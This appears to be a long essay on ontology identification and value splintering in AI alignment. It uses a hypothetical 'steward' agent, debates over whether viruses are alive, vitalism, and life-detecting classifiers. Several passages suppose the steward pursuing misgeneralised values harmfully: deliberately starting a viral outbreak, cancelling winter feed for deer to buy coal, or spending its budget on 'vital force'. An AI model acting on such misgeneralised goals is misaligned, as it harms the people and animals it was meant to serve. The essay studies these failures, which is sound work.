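De Blanc's agent replaces one model with another, but one objection is that a well-designed agent would never do so. A Bayesian agent starts with a fixed set of hypotheses and a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. Learning changes the probabilities but never adds a hypothesis. If the designers define the utility function over the same hypotheses, everything the agent can ever believe already has a score. When something unforeseen happens, the agent either becomes more and more confused or explains it in the old terms, and in both cases its utility function still applies. On this view, the wider problem is value generalisation, or how a value learned from some cases extends to others. An agent that generalises well in ordinary cases would probably continue to do so when its model changed, and one that generalises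 badly would be dangerous long before then.

Even an agent that keeps its model can fail to pursue what its makers wanted. The diamond-maker that could only consider worlds made of basic atoms ended up caring about an imaginary world outside a simulation. *Ontology identification* adds that refusing to consider a kind of world amounts to not caring about it, since an agent that gives zero probability to every world containing nuclei behaves exactly like one that considers such worlds possible but is indifferent to everything that happens in them.

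The steward is a small example of this. Suppose it can think only in terms of "alive" and "dead", and the dead never revive. It warms a motionless worm, and the worm crawls away. In the old terms, the worm may have been alive all along while the camera missed its movements, in which case every frozen worm is worth a full point. Or the heater may have destroyed a dead worm and produced a live one, in which case frozen worms are worth nothing. With suitable details, both explanations predict the same pictures from the camera, so no evidence can distinguish them. The steward's choice between them therefore depends on its prior, and whoever wrote the prior was probably thinking about which explanations are simple rather than what a frozen worm is worth.

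A more careful version of the fixed-prior design starts from a much richer set of hypotheses. *Ontology identification* suggests using all causal models, which include any process a computer could simulate, and defining the goal as whatever caused certain labelled sensory data. Such an agent might never meet evidence it couldn't express. But a picture of a diamond has many causes, including the light, the diamond and the geological pressure that formed the diamond. Similarly, the causes of a picture of a crawling worm would include the worm, the egg it hatched from and, for the permafrost worms, the person who thawed it. The steward's makers would still have to say which of these they meant.

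The objection is right, though, that the problem isn't limited to replacing one model with another. De Blanc partly concedes this in the paper's closing remarks, which suggest giving the agent a single model from the start, assigning utilities to only some of its states, and having it generalise to the rest. In the steward's case, the model would include "suspended" from the first day, but with no utility assigned. The model would never change, but the steward would still face the same question when it found the first frozen worm, and would have to ask its makers or work out an answer from what they had told it about deer and stones.

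## Viruses and the splitting of one concept into several

A frozen worm gives the steward one new state to value, whereas viruses may show that "living" is several concepts that the steward's examples never separated. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher formerly at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls this splintering and has given a formal account of it.

### Armstrong's account of a changing model

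Armstrong treats a model as three things, {F, E, Q}. F is the set of features the model uses. E is the set of environments it covers, each a combination of feature values. Q gives the probability of some features when others are known. In the ideal-gas model, for example, the features are pressure, volume, temperature and amount of gas, the environments are ordinary conditions, and Q is the gas law, which gives any one feature from the other three.

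A refinement {F*, E*, Q*} covers everything the old model covered and draws more distinctions. For gases, it might add the space that the molecules take up, which differs between nitrogen and oxygen. A map q takes new environments back to old ones. In the gas example, q drops this extra feature, so a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen at the same temperature and pressure both become "a litre of gas". Every old environment must have at least one new environment that maps to it, but some new environments may have no old counterpart. Armstrong writes E*₀ for the set of new environments that do.

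The new model must also predict at least as well as the old one. To compare them, Armstrong translates a probability from the old model, such as that of E₁ given E₂, into the new model as Q*(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂)), where q⁻¹ gives all the new environments that q maps to an old one. For gases, this means averaging over the different kinds of molecule.

Let R be the old value, which gives every old environment a score. A refactoring is a new value R* such that

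R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E*₀.

The equation fixes the score of every new environment that has an old counterpart, so all refactorings agree on those scores. It does not constrain the scores of other new environments. A value splinters when several equally natural refactorings give different scores to environments outside E*₀.

Many changes of world model don't split a concept. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, Armstrong said that an old concept sometimes has only one real successor and sometimes several. Temperature has at least two: the quantity that physicists define from energy and entropy, and the feeling of hot and cold. Armstrong places all such changes on a continuum, from a repainted car, which is obviously still a car, to a complete change of world model.

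### Three rules that agree about deer

Suppose the steward's old model has the single feature "living", and its new model has three features instead: made of cells, runs its own metabolism, and gets copied with heritable variation (meaning that copies differ slightly and pass on the differences). The deer, oaks and bacteria in its training examples have all three, and the stones and machines have none. The map q therefore sends "all three" to "living" and "none" to "not living", and has no value for other combinations. Several familiar things have other combinations:

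| Thing | Made of cells | Runs its own metabolism | Gets copied with heritable variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free virus particle | No | No | Yes, by a cell |
| Infected bacterium whose own chromosome is gone | Yes | Yes, under the virus's direction | The virus does, the bacterium doesn't |
| Mule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Human red blood cell | Yes | Yes | No |
| Prion | No | No | Yes, but only as a shape |
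| Flame | No | Partly | No |

A prion is a misfolded protein that makes normal proteins of the same kind misfold in the same way. Prions come in strains that can vary, so something is inherited without genes. A flame takes in fuel and oxygen and releases energy, but it doesn't build its own parts. It can light another flame, but the way the new flame burns depends on its own fuel, and it inherits nothing from the old one.

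The steward could give each feature a weight and score a thing by adding up the weights of the features it has. If the weights are α for cells, β for metabolism and γ for copying, and α + β + γ = 1, then a deer scores 1 and a stone scores 0. Every such rule is a refactoring. A virus particle scores γ and a mule scores α + β. These two scores always add up to 1, so a rule that gives viruses a score of 1 must give mules a score of 0.

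Other rules avoid that trade-off. "Alive if it has any of the three" counts both the virus and the mule, "alive if it has all three" counts neither, and "alive if it has at least two" counts only the mule. Most people would probably choose the last rule because they already think a mule is alive, but the steward's examples contain no mules.

These three features wouldn't be enough for everybody either. The mule and the red blood cell have the same answers in the table, yet people who would mourn a mule don't mourn the red cells their bodies replace every day. The difference is that a mule is a whole animal and a red cell is part of one. The steward would need a fourth feature to respect that difference, which would create more combinations that its examples don't cover.

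The new model can also reveal that the old labels conflict. The steward's makers labelled water as not living and bacteria as living, but pond water is full of bacteria. Once the steward looks at the pond through a microscope, no exact refactoring can satisfy both labels. Armstrong allows a refactoring to match the old value approximately, so the steward can treat the "water" label as a slight error, but someone still has to decide which label was wrong.

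### What makes a refactoring natural

Armstrong does not formally define "natural". Roughly, a natural refactoring is simple to state in the new features and stays close to the old value. A condition like this is necessary because "count living things, except deer born after next Tuesday" also fits every old example. Without it, any value would split into several whenever the agent met anything new.

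The condition also has to rule out weights such as α = β = 0.6 and γ = −0.2. These add up to 1, and the rule still gives every deer and stone the right score. But each virus particle scores −0.2, so the steward would improve its total by destroying viruses even if they did no harm.

How simple a rule is depends on the features available for stating it. If "cell" is a basic feature of the new model, "count cells" is a short rule. If the basic features are genes and molecules, that rule has to define "cell" as an arrangement of membranes and proteins, and "count whatever gets copied" is shorter. The steward's value would then depend on which features were convenient to program as basic, much as the value of a frozen animal under de Blanc's method depended on the number of heaters.

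*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a primer that Armstrong co-wrote, advises extending a concept so that it keeps as much of its meaning as possible. Its example is a police AI that still defines death as the heart stopping and therefore arrests heart-transplant surgeons. The advice works there because people can say what the old definition was for. It doesn't help the steward choose between cells, metabolism and copying, because each preserves everything the examples conveyed.

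An agent can use unlabelled examples to learn which distinctions it needs. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong describes images with one handwritten digit above another. In the labelled images both digits are zeros or both are ones, so a program could learn to read the top digit, the bottom digit or any single curve of either. If it then sees many unlabelled images with a zero above a one, it learns that the two digits can differ and that it needs to ask which one matters. Similarly, the steward would learn from a survey of a pond that copying can occur without metabolism, but not which of the two the makers cared about.

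The order in which an agent learns things also matters. Suppose a steward has a microscope and at first describes things only by whether they have cells. When it encounters viruses, its value extends to them in one simple way, and they score 0. By the time it learns about genes, its value is already "count cells", so it sees nothing to decide. Another steward starts with a DNA sequencer and describes things only by whether they get copied. It gives each virus a score of 1 and keeps that score when it learns about cells. The two stewards had the same labels and end up with the same model, but they disagree about every virus in the reserve, and neither noticed an ambiguity.

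Armstrong's remedy is to compare each new model with the model of the original training examples rather than with the model just before it. Either steward would then find that several rules fit those examples. It could ask its makers which rule they meant, or act cautiously until it knew.

### A pond with ten viruses per bacterium

Suppose the reserve has a pond with 10¹⁵ bacteria and 10¹⁶ free virus particles. *Viral information* gives a figure of about ten million viruses per millilitre of seawater. At that density, the pond would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water, so it could measure 25 by 40 metres and be one metre deep. If the steward counts things made of cells, the pond contains 10¹⁵ living things. If it counts things that get copied with heritable variation, the total is eleven times as large, at 1.1 × 10¹⁶. If it gives the three features equal weight, each virus counts as a third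 of a living thing and the total is about 4.3 × 10¹⁵.

These totals lead to opposite policies. Suppose an outbreak would kill 1% of the bacteria by bursting them, and each burst cell would release 50 new virus particles. A steward that counts cells would lose 10¹³ living things, or 1% of its total, so it has a reason to filter out the viruses. A steward that counts whatever gets copied would lose the same 10¹³ bacteria but gain 5 × 10¹⁴ viruses, raising its total by about 4.5%. It has a reason to start the outbreak, at least as long as the bacteria grow back.

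Counting viruses as alive makes much less difference if "amount of life" means total weight rather than a headcount. If a virus particle has a hundredth of the mass of a bacterium, which is an overestimate for most viruses, ten of them per bacterium add only 10% to the weight of life in the pond. A headcount also has a worse problem, because the reserve's forty deer are negligible beside 10¹⁵ bacteria whether or not viruses count. Makers who cared about deer could not have meant a plain headcount. Using total weight would reduce the disagreement between the split concepts to a size the makers might tolerate, but it would not solve the problem of the mule.

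The figure of ten viruses per cell is uncertain. Roux and Brum (2023), in *Counting dots or counting reads*, found about 1,550 publications on Google Scholar that repeat some version of it. Ten is a fair median for some waters, but they report that the ratio typically varies a hundredfold to a thousandfold between aquatic samples. *Deciphering the virus-to-prokaryote ratio (VPR)*, which draws on 210 publications and covers many kinds of environment, found that the ratio varied over six orders of magnitude. The much-quoted total of 10³¹ viruses on Earth can't confirm the ratio, because *Viral information* obtains it by multiplying an estimate of 10³⁰ microbes by ten.

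A pond is best compared with other inland waters. *Virus ecology of fluvial systems* gives them a typical range of 1 to 100 viruses per bacterium and a mean of 20 to 25, compared with 5 to 15 in the open sea. With *r* viruses per bacterium, the choice of rule changes the headcount by a factor of 1 + *r*. That factor would be 21 to 26 for an average inland water, so the example's factor of 11 is on the low side.

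Those ratios come from counting glowing dots in stained water. Some of the dots are membrane bubbles that contain DNA, and the dye misses some real viruses. Researchers can instead compare the number of viral genes and cellular genes in a sample. According to *Megataxonomy and global ecology of the virosphere*, this method gives an average of about 2 viruses per microbe over all environments and 3 to 4 in water. But neither method consistently gives the higher ratio. Roux and Brum recount that when López-García and colleagues used both on the same freshwater samples, the gene counts gave more than twice the ratio that the dot counts did.

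The two counts differ partly because the gene count includes viral genomes lying dormant inside a bacterium's chromosome, which can't be seen under a microscope. So even a steward that had decided to count viruses would have to decide whether a dormant one is a separate living thing or part of its host's DNA.

### Whether biologists count viruses as alive

Purificación López-García, who led that gene count, and David Moreira had argued in 2009 that viruses are not alive and have no place in the tree of life. Viruses have no metabolism for energy or carbon, so they don't meet any definition based on self-maintenance. They might meet a definition based on evolution, but so would computer viruses, which few people call alive. Moreira and López-García also deny that viruses evolve by themselves. Viral mutations arise when cells copy viruses, so in the two authors' view cells evolve viruses, much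 as people evolve technology.

Moreira and López-García support this with a thought experiment about a sterile planet that has everything life needs. If someone seeded it with every known virus, the viruses would decay, but if someone seeded it with every known bacterium, some would survive, multiply and colonise the planet. The test does separate viruses from bacteria, but it is too strict for the steward's purposes, because a herd of deer alone on that planet would starve. Moreira and López-García could answer that a deer runs its own metabolism until it starves and a virus particle never does, but that argument depends on metabolism, and the thought experiment adds little to it.

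Their other arguments concern ancestry. All cells descend from a common ancestor, while no gene is common to all viruses, which probably arose several times. This is a good reason to leave viruses off a family tree, but a weaker reason to call them lifeless. If life had started twice on Earth, biologists would need two trees, and the organisms on the second would still be alive. *Reasons to include viruses in the tree of life*, a published reply, accepts that viruses may be "molecular parasites" but says they are living entities.

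An essay in Inference argues that viruses are alive because they can be ill. Some giant viruses are infected by other viruses, called virophages, and then produce deformed particles, which the essay treats as a sign of illness. The argument depends on the word "ill". People also say that a computer is infected without meaning that it is alive, and a damaged program can produce damaged copies.

Forterre, in *The Origin, Nature and Definition of Viruses (and Life)* (2017), objects that both sides usually focus on the virion, the particle that drifts between cells, which is only one stage of the virus. Once inside a bacterium, a virus may destroy the bacterium's chromosome and turn its metabolism to making more virions. Forterre calls the resulting cell a virocell and regards it as a cellular organism that belongs to the virus. If the bacterium survives and keeps dividing while it makes virions,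 Forterre calls it a ribovirocell and counts two organisms in one cell.

On this view, counting virions to find the number of viruses is like counting fish eggs to find the number of fish. Forterre pointed out in an earlier article that virocells can't outnumber cells, because virocells are infected cells. For the pond, this removes most of the elevenfold difference. If viruses have completely taken over a tenth of the bacteria, the pond still contains 10¹⁵ living things. If virus and bacterium share each of those cells, it contains 1.1 × 10¹⁵. Even if each cell in the pond contained one living virus alongside the bacterium, the total would only double.

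Moreira and López-García had already rejected a similar proposal, in which the real virus is the "factory" it builds inside a cell. They object that an organism's definition shouldn't need parts of another organism, or the definition of a tapeworm would have to include the person it lives in. The comparison fits a virus that shares its cell, but it seems weak for a full virocell, because a tapeworm doesn't destroy its host's genes and use its own to run the host's body. Marine biologists also use the category. *Viral infection in the ocean* describes virocells with their own metabolism, which makes lipids found in no healthy cell.

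Some of this dispute is about facts. Moreira and López-García hold that viruses acquired most of their recognisable genes from cells, whereas Forterre holds that most viral genes arose in viruses and that far more genes have moved from viruses to cells than the other way. Mammals, for instance, build the placenta with proteins that came from a virus. Better data could settle where the genes came from, but not whether the steward should protect a virion. Moreira and López-García say that whether viruses are alive follows logically from the definition of life one adopts. That is surely right, so the steward still has to choose a definition.

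Forterre doesn't think the virocell settles the matter either. The smallest known virus has two genes, one for copying itself and one for its protein coat. The smallest known plasmid, a loop of DNA that cells carry and copy, has only the copying gene. If the virus is alive and the plasmid isn't, the coat gene alone makes the difference. Mitochondria, the structures that supply energy in animal and plant cells, raise the same problem. They descend from free-living bacteria that lost their independence so gradually that no one can say when they stopped being organisms.

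Forterre therefore proposes to call every separate biological object alive if it takes part in the process of life, including chromosomes and single proteins. This is consistent, but it would work very badly as a way to count living things. A bacterium contains millions of protein molecules, so proteins would make up almost all of the steward's total, and the steward would manage the reserve to favor whatever made the most protein.

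### A cell that lives almost like a virus

Moreira and López-García argued that bacteria that can live only inside other cells should be treated differently from viruses because these bacteria keep some metabolism of their own and descend from free-living ancestors. A microbe discovered in 2025 challenges the first reason.

In *A cellular entity retaining only its replicative core*, Harada, Nishimura and colleagues describe *Sukunaarchaeum mirabile*, which they found among microbes associated with a single-celled plankton organism. It belongs to the archaea, a group of single-celled organisms distinct from bacteria. Its genome has only 238,000 base pairs, less than half as many as the smallest archaeal genome known before and about a fifth as many as the genome of Mimivirus, a giant virus. The team checked this surprising figure with different sequencing technologies and several assembly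 programs, which all produced the same genome, according to Quanta Magazine's *A Cell So Minimal That It Challenges Definitions of Life* (2025).

Nearly all of *Sukunaarchaeum*'s recognisable genes help copy its DNA and make proteins. ScienceAlert quotes the team as saying it lacks "virtually all recognizable metabolic pathways", so it must depend on a host for almost everything else. Unlike a virus, it has genes for ribosomes, the machines that build proteins. In IFLScience's *Curious New Microbe With Tiny Genome Toes The Line*, the team calls it "clearly cellular" but also says it comes closer than any other known cell to living like a virus. The team based that description on its genome because they had not yet photographed it.

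*Sukunaarchaeum* is made of cells and copied with heritable variation but has almost no metabolism, a combination missing from the table. If the steward requires a metabolism, it has to exclude an organism that biologists call a cell without hesitation. If it relaxes that requirement because *Sukunaarchaeum* makes its own proteins, it still excludes viruses, but it now relies on ribosomes, which the steward's makers never mentioned. It could also rely on ancestry, Moreira and López-García's second reason, which would include *Sukunaarchaeum* too.

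Ancestry has also become less reliable. In *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* (2025), King and colleagues used AI models trained on DNA sequences to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. They used a small, well-studied virus called ΦX174 as their template, made the designed genomes in the laboratory and tested them on bacteria. Sixteen produced working viruses, some of which outgrew ΦX174 in competition. These viruses resemble ΦX174, but their genomes came from a computer file rather than from a parent virus.

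The known range of cells therefore now extends closer to viruses, and designed genomes have made new viruses easier to produce. A steward that counts whatever gets copied as life could order new kinds of virus and grow them by the trillion. It would also have to consider whether the file containing a virus's genome counts as life, and self-copying code makes that question harder.

### A definition settled by treaty

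Governments have had to decide what counts as living without waiting for biologists to agree. The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a treaty adopted in 2000, regulates the movement of genetically modified organisms between countries. Article 3 defines a living organism as "any biological entity capable of transferring or replicating genetic material", including sterile organisms, viruses and viroids. A viroid is a loop of RNA that infects plants and has no protein coat or genes for proteins.

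This rule settles most of the cases in the table. Viruses and infected bacteria count as living, and so do mules, since the treaty mentions sterile organisms. Prions and flames don't count because they have no genetic material, and neither do human red blood cells, which lose their DNA as they mature. The treaty also names viruses explicitly, since the general phrase alone might have left them in doubt because a virus needs a cell to replicate its genes.

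Their choice suits the treaty's purpose, which is to control things that could spread modified genes. A virus can do that whether or not it has a metabolism. The steward has a different purpose, and under the same definition it would protect viroids from a gardener trying to cure an infected plant. The steward therefore still needs its own definition, but the treaty shows how people can reach one, by asking what the concept is for and then listing the doubtful cases they know about.

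A list covers only the cases its writers thought of. Synthetic biologists now build protocells, which are membrane bubbles containing some of a cell's molecules. They also use cell-free systems, in which the contents of broken cells still make proteins from DNA in a test tube. In 2015, an expert group under the Convention on Biological Diversity, the Cartagena Protocol's parent treaty, noted that there may be no consensus on whether some products of synthetic biology, such as protocells, are living.

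The treaty's wording can be read to include or exclude a cell-free system. With the right enzymes, the mixture can replicate DNA, which seems to satisfy the definition. But somebody has to supply the enzymes and raw materials, and replication stops when they run out, so the mixture looks more like a laboratory reagent than an organism. Dependence on outside help can't be the reason to exclude it, though, because viruses also depend on outside help and the treaty includes them. Governments can leave the question open until they have to rule on a shipment, but a steward using the treaty's definition would have to decide as soon as a visiting biologist left a test tube of the mixture in the reserve.

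## Life described as chemistry, from vital force to trained classifiers

A chemical model of the reserve lists molecules and reactions and need not include organisms. Many of the same molecules are found in a live deer and in venison. Scientists made a similar change in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, when they gave up the idea that living matter contains a special force. They still called deer, oaks and yeast alive and treated them much as before. Whether the steward could do the same depends on what its makers attached its value to.

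### The end of the vital force

Vitalists held that living things contain something that physics and chemistry cannot explain. Some thought of it as a kind of soul that directs the body, others as a natural force like gravity. Jöns Jacob Berzelius, a leading chemist of the 1820s, believed the elements follow different laws in living bodies than in dead matter. If he was right, chemists should not have been able to make the compounds of living bodies in a flask.

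In 1828, Berzelius's former student Friedrich Wöhler mixed silver cyanate with ammonium chloride, expecting ammonium cyanate, and obtained crystals of urea, a substance chemists knew from urine. The experiment showed that making urea takes no special force, but not that chemists could do without living things, because cyanates at that time came from animal materials such as blood and horn, as Wöhler admitted to Berzelius. A vitalist could reply that the force had acted before the experiment began. Hermann Kolbe weakened that reply in 1845 by making acetic acid, the acid in vinegar, from a compound of carbon and sulphur. But a vitalist could still hold that only a vital force could assemble a cell, even if chemists might one day make every compound in it.

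Louis Pasteur had argued that only living yeast turns sugar into alcohol. In 1897, Eduard Buchner ground yeast with sand, pressed the juice out of the broken cells and added sugar. The juice produced carbon dioxide and alcohol. Some critics suggested that it contained bits of living protoplasm, but it went on fermenting after Buchner added antiseptics that stop living yeast. Later chemists traced the effect to a series of enzymes, proteins that speed up reactions. Fermentation could therefore continue outside a living cell, although the juice couldn't grow or make more of itself and had to come from living yeast.

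Vitalism persisted after both experiments. In the 1890s Hans Driesch separated the cells of very young sea urchin embryos and found that a single cell could still grow into a complete larva. He came to believe that no machine could do this, and he defended a vital principle well into the twentieth century. Biologists gradually abandoned the idea as they explained one process after another without it.

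When biologists gave up vital force, nobody concluded that yeast had never been alive, because biologists could still point at living things such as deer. Chemists had earlier given up phlogiston, a substance they once thought escaped from burning things, but kept the word "burning" because they could still point at fires.

### Words that refer through examples

*Why astrobiologists should NOT get rid of the term ‘life’* (Cleland, 2022) draws on the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Saul Kripke, who argued that nobody can define the term for a natural kind, a category whose membership depends on nature and not on human convention. On their account, speakers fix what "water" refers to by pointing at samples. The word then applies to whatever has the same underlying nature, even if nobody yet knows what that nature is.

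People can therefore be wrong about water and still be talking about it. Primordial Scoop's *Why the term 'life' is important to research in astrobiology* (2022) recounts that the alchemists believed water was an indivisible element. They still meant the same substance that chemists study now. Likewise, the vitalists were talking about real deer, even though their theory about them was false.

Cleland and Chyba (2002), in *Defining ‘Life’*, compare trying to define life with trying to define water before chemists knew about molecules. People could then only list properties, such as being wet, odourless, tasteless and thirst-quenching. Other substances might share those properties, and different people would list different properties. Molecular theory identified water as H₂O, which also covers steam, ice and the unfamiliar kinds of ice that form under high pressure. Cleland and Chyba regard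 this as a discovery about water more than a decision about a word, and they expect the argument over life to continue until biologists have a comparable theory.

Such a theory can overrule familiar labels. In the seventeenth century people debated whether bats were birds, and better knowledge of physiology later put them among the mammals. A theory can also leave people with a choice. What people called jade turned out to be two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and collectors cannot decide by chemical analysis which of them to keep valuing.

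For the steward, this approach suggests the rule "value whatever has the same underlying nature as the labelled examples". If vital force disappears from its model, the steward still has the examples and can look for something else they have in common. But deer, oaks and bacteria share carbon compounds, DNA, cells and an ancestor, and the rule doesn't specify which of these is the underlying nature. A microbe from Mars might have cells but no DNA, and the steward couldn't tell from the rule whether to value it.

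Even the theory of water doesn't fully replace the everyday concept. Cleland points out that "water" can't simply mean H₂O, because a single molecule has no temperature. This is one reason to keep the everyday concept alongside the new one.

### Whether life is a natural kind

The rule also assumes that the examples have a single underlying nature. Cleland and Chyba allow that life may not be a natural kind, in which case its definition will always be a matter of linguistic choice. Machery, in *Why I Stopped Worrying About the Definition of Life*, goes further, arguing that defining life is either impossible or pointless. In his view, the everyday concept has no definition because people classify things by, for example, how closely they resemble typical cases, rather than by checking a list of necessary features. Scientists could define a concept of their own, but each discipline would produce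 a different definition, and there would be no principled reason to prefer one.

Machery also finds a tension in Cleland and Chyba's argument. They object to a Darwinian definition partly because mules can't reproduce, but using mules as a counterexample relies on the everyday concept of life, since the two sides share no scientific one. Yet Cleland and Chyba also hold that only a scientific discovery can settle the matter. They could answer that people treated water the same way, choosing samples by the everyday concept until a successful theory entitled chemists to correct it. That answer seems sound, but it doesn't help the steward until such a theory arrives.

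*Scientific progress, normative discussions, and the pragmatic account of definitions of life* (Schoenmakers, 2023) surveys other doubts. The philosopher Jiri Benovsky holds that "is alive", unlike "is round", doesn't name a genuine property, and that people misapply a fiction to many different objects. If Benovsky is right, a steward that values being alive has the same problem as one that values vital force. The ecologist Rob Hengeveld, who studied ground beetles, never felt the need for a definition of life. Schoenmakers argues that definitions of life are tools, which researchers should judge by their usefulness. Critics object that such tools can't separate living from non-living things.

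Biologists have made great discoveries without settling where that line is, as Schoenmakers notes, but the steward has to draw one in every budget.

### An agent that values only vital force

Makers could also attach a value directly to a term in the agent's model instead of relying on examples, as the programmers of the diamond-maker did. Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, describes this agent in its entry *Ontology identification problem*. The agent's model represents a carbon atom by the number 6 and a list of the atoms bonded to it, and its utility function counts every 6 whose list contains exactly four other 6s.

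Real carbon atoms have parts, so nothing in the real world matches the agent's concept of carbon as a basic object with no parts. The agent therefore cares only about a kind of carbon that doesn't exist.

The same mistake is easy to make with life. Suppose someone had built the steward in 1820 and taught it the science of the day. Its model might explain the labels by a hidden variable, vital force, which every living example has and every non-living one lacks. The makers check that the variable matches all the labels and define utility as the number of things that contain vital force. The steward then learns chemistry and becomes almost certain that no such force exists.

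Let ε be the small probability that it still gives to vital force. For an action *a*, let *V*(*a*) be the number of things with vital force that it expects to result if the force exists. If the force doesn't exist, every outcome is worth 0, so the action's expected utility is

(1−ε) × 0 + ε × *V*(*a*) = ε*V*(*a*)

Every action's score is multiplied by the same factor ε, so the steward makes the same choice whether ε is 0.9 or one in a billion. Chemistry affects its decisions only by changing which kind of vital force seems least unlikely.

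Suppose the steward is unsure whether every organism has vital force or only embryos do, as Driesch's experiments might suggest. It can save either a pond with 1,000 adult frogs or a pond with 400 fertilised eggs, and for simplicity it ignores what the eggs will become. At first it considers the organism theory four times as likely as the embryo theory. The frogs score 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 and the eggs score (4 + 1) × 400 = 2,000, so it saves the frogs.

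Buchner's experiment on yeast juice then counts against the theory that yeast contains vital force. If the embryo theory becomes four times as likely as the yeast theory, the frogs score 1,000 and the eggs still score 2,000, so the steward saves the eggs. The experiment has changed which pond the steward saves, although the steward is almost certain that neither pond contains any vital force.

As long as this steward favours the organism theory, it will look after the reserve quite well, and its makers may not notice anything wrong. They might find out if a visitor offered to sell it a bottle of vital force. If the force doesn't exist, wasting the whole budget counts as no loss to the steward. It therefore considers only whether the bottle would add more than spending the money on deer if the force did exist.

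Arbital points out that a realistic agent would describe the world on several levels, thinking about wings when it designs an aeroplane and about atoms when it does chemistry. That alone wouldn't be enough for the vital-force steward, because its new model may still contain deer, as large collections of molecules, but its utility function doesn't refer to deer. Arbital calls the missing step utility rebinding. The steward's makers could improve its chances by keeping the labelled examples and telling it that they take priority over any variable that explains them.

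### The carbon-14 question

An agent that succeeds in rebinding its value still has to decide what the value covers. Arbital's example is carbon-14, which has six protons and bonds like ordinary carbon, but has eight neutrons instead of the usual six. Carbon-14 counts as carbon if the word now means any atom with six protons, but not if the atom must also have six neutrons. The two rules give nearly the same total for natural diamond, because about 99% of natural carbon has six neutrons.

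The agent might be able to decide which rule to adopt if it knows what the diamonds are for, but not by learning more physics. Half of any quantity of carbon-14 turns into nitrogen in about 5,700 years, so the agent has a reason to leave it out if its makers want diamonds to last for ever, but not if they need a drill bit next week.

The steward could face a similar case in chemistry. Amino acids and sugars can have mirror-image forms, and organisms on Earth build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars. If a laboratory built a bacterium with every molecule reversed, the bacterium would grow and divide like an ordinary one, given suitable food. The steward's old model had no molecules in it, so it could not distinguish the two.

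A rule based on growth and metabolism would count the mirror bacterium as alive, but a rule based on ancestry or on the exact molecules in the labelled examples would not. The makers presumably cared about what bacteria do, not the handedness of their sugars. They might still want to keep the mirror bacterium out of the reserve, in case it harmed everything else there.

### Boundaries learned from molecules

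Chemists have also trained programs to distinguish material that life produced from material that it didn't, instead of writing such rules by hand. They mainly want to find traces of life in ancient rocks and on other worlds. *A robust, agnostic molecular biosignature based on machine learning* (Cleaves, Hystad and colleagues, 2023) used 134 samples, including living cells, fossil material, meteorites and laboratory mixtures, and reached an accuracy of about 90%. *Organic geochemical evidence for life in Archean rocks* (Wong, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 406 samples.

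Wong and colleagues heat between 10 and 100 micrograms of a sample to 610 °C, which breaks its large molecules into fragments. A long, thin column separates the fragments by how quickly they pass through it, and a mass spectrometer measures their masses. This produces a grid of 3,240 time steps by 151 masses, or 489,240 numbers. Removing noise and redundant entries leaves 8,149 features. A random forest of 1,000 decision trees then classifies the sample, without anyone having to identify any of its molecules. The sample's score is the share of trees that classify it as biological, so 700 trees would give a score of 0.70.

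In *Discriminating abiotic and biotic organics in meteorite and terrestrial samples*, Saeedi, Buckner and colleagues (2025) developed LifeTracer, a program that works on compounds a solvent can extract. Two columns separate the compounds, and the program learns a weight for each of 9,152 features. Each time, the team trained it on 16 samples and tested it on the other two.

| Classifier | Biological examples | Non-biological examples | Correct | Errors |
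|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, modern life | 97 samples from modern plants and animals | 42 meteorites and 35 synthetic samples | 171 of 174 (98%) | A root, a tree sap and one synthetic sample |
| Wong and colleagues, ancient life | 87 ancient samples, including coal and fossil wood | The same 77 | 152 of 164 (93%) | 4 biological and 8 non-biological samples |
| Wong and colleagues, ancient life without coal or fossil wood | 89 ancient rocks | The same 77 | 148 of 166 (89%) | 8 meteorites and 10 synthetic samples |
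| LifeTracer | 10 soils and rocks | 8 meteorites | Over 87% | About 2 of 18 on average |

The modern-life classifier has the best score in the table, but it wrongly rejected 34 of 49 samples of coal, fossil wood and similar material. Wong and colleagues explain that a random forest can't correctly classify kinds of sample that were missing from its training. Another forest, which they trained to separate this material from meteorites, was right 97% of the time. The researchers used the same method of measurement for both forests but chose different training examples, and that changed which side of the boundary coal usually fell on.

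The number of examples in each group also matters. When the team trained a random forest on 42 meteorites and only nine fossil animals, it classified eight of the nine animals as meteorites, because random forests tend to put members of a small group into a larger one. A steward that had seen thousands of machines and only a few fungi might make a similar mistake.

The classifier trained without coal or fossil wood correctly identified all 89 of its biological samples, but it also labelled 18 non-biological samples as biological, including polystyrene, which scored 0.61. Wong and colleagues therefore recommend trusting a result only when both ancient-life classifiers give a score of at least 0.60. None of the 77 non-biological samples passed this test, while 11 ancient samples did, the oldest from a South African rock formation 3.33 billion years old.

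LifeTracer's accuracy is less certain because it is based on 18 samples, and meteorites and soil differ in more than their connection with life. The best sign of a meteorite was naphthalene, which the program detected in seven of the eight meteorites. Saeedi and colleagues also identified environmental contaminants among the compounds, so the program may partly have learned to tell whether a sample came from Earth or space.

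All these classifiers detect material that life has made, whether or not anything in it is alive. Wong and colleagues' "modern animals" had recently died, and LifeTracer's examples included no organisms except any living in the soil. Cleaves and colleagues' method identified materials including shells, human hair, coal and amber as biological (NASA, 2023). That is the right result for a geologist looking for traces of life in a rock.

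The same data might support a finer distinction. The team's conference abstract, *A Robust Molecular Biosignature Based on Machine Learning* (2023), reported that coal and petroleum follow a different trend from living cells. In *Identifying molecules as biosignatures with assembly theory and mass spectrometry* (2021), Marshall, Mathis and colleagues measured how complex molecules are to build, and they put coal and burnt yeast in a separate class of dead material.

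### What the steward would protect

Suppose the steward adopts a classifier trained on modern and fossil material as its concept of life, and measures the amount of life by weight. Deer and oaks still count as life, as the steward's makers intended. But the makers labelled stones as not living, and many of the samples that Wong and colleagues attribute to life are stones, so shale with enough ancient organic matter would now qualify for protection.

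The steward would have a much stronger incentive to buy coal. If the reserve's forty deer weigh 60 kilograms each, the herd weighs 2.4 tonnes. A 25-tonne lorry-load of coal weighs about ten times as much and needs no feeding, fencing or veterinary care. The steward could greatly increase its total by cancelling the winter feed and ordering coal.

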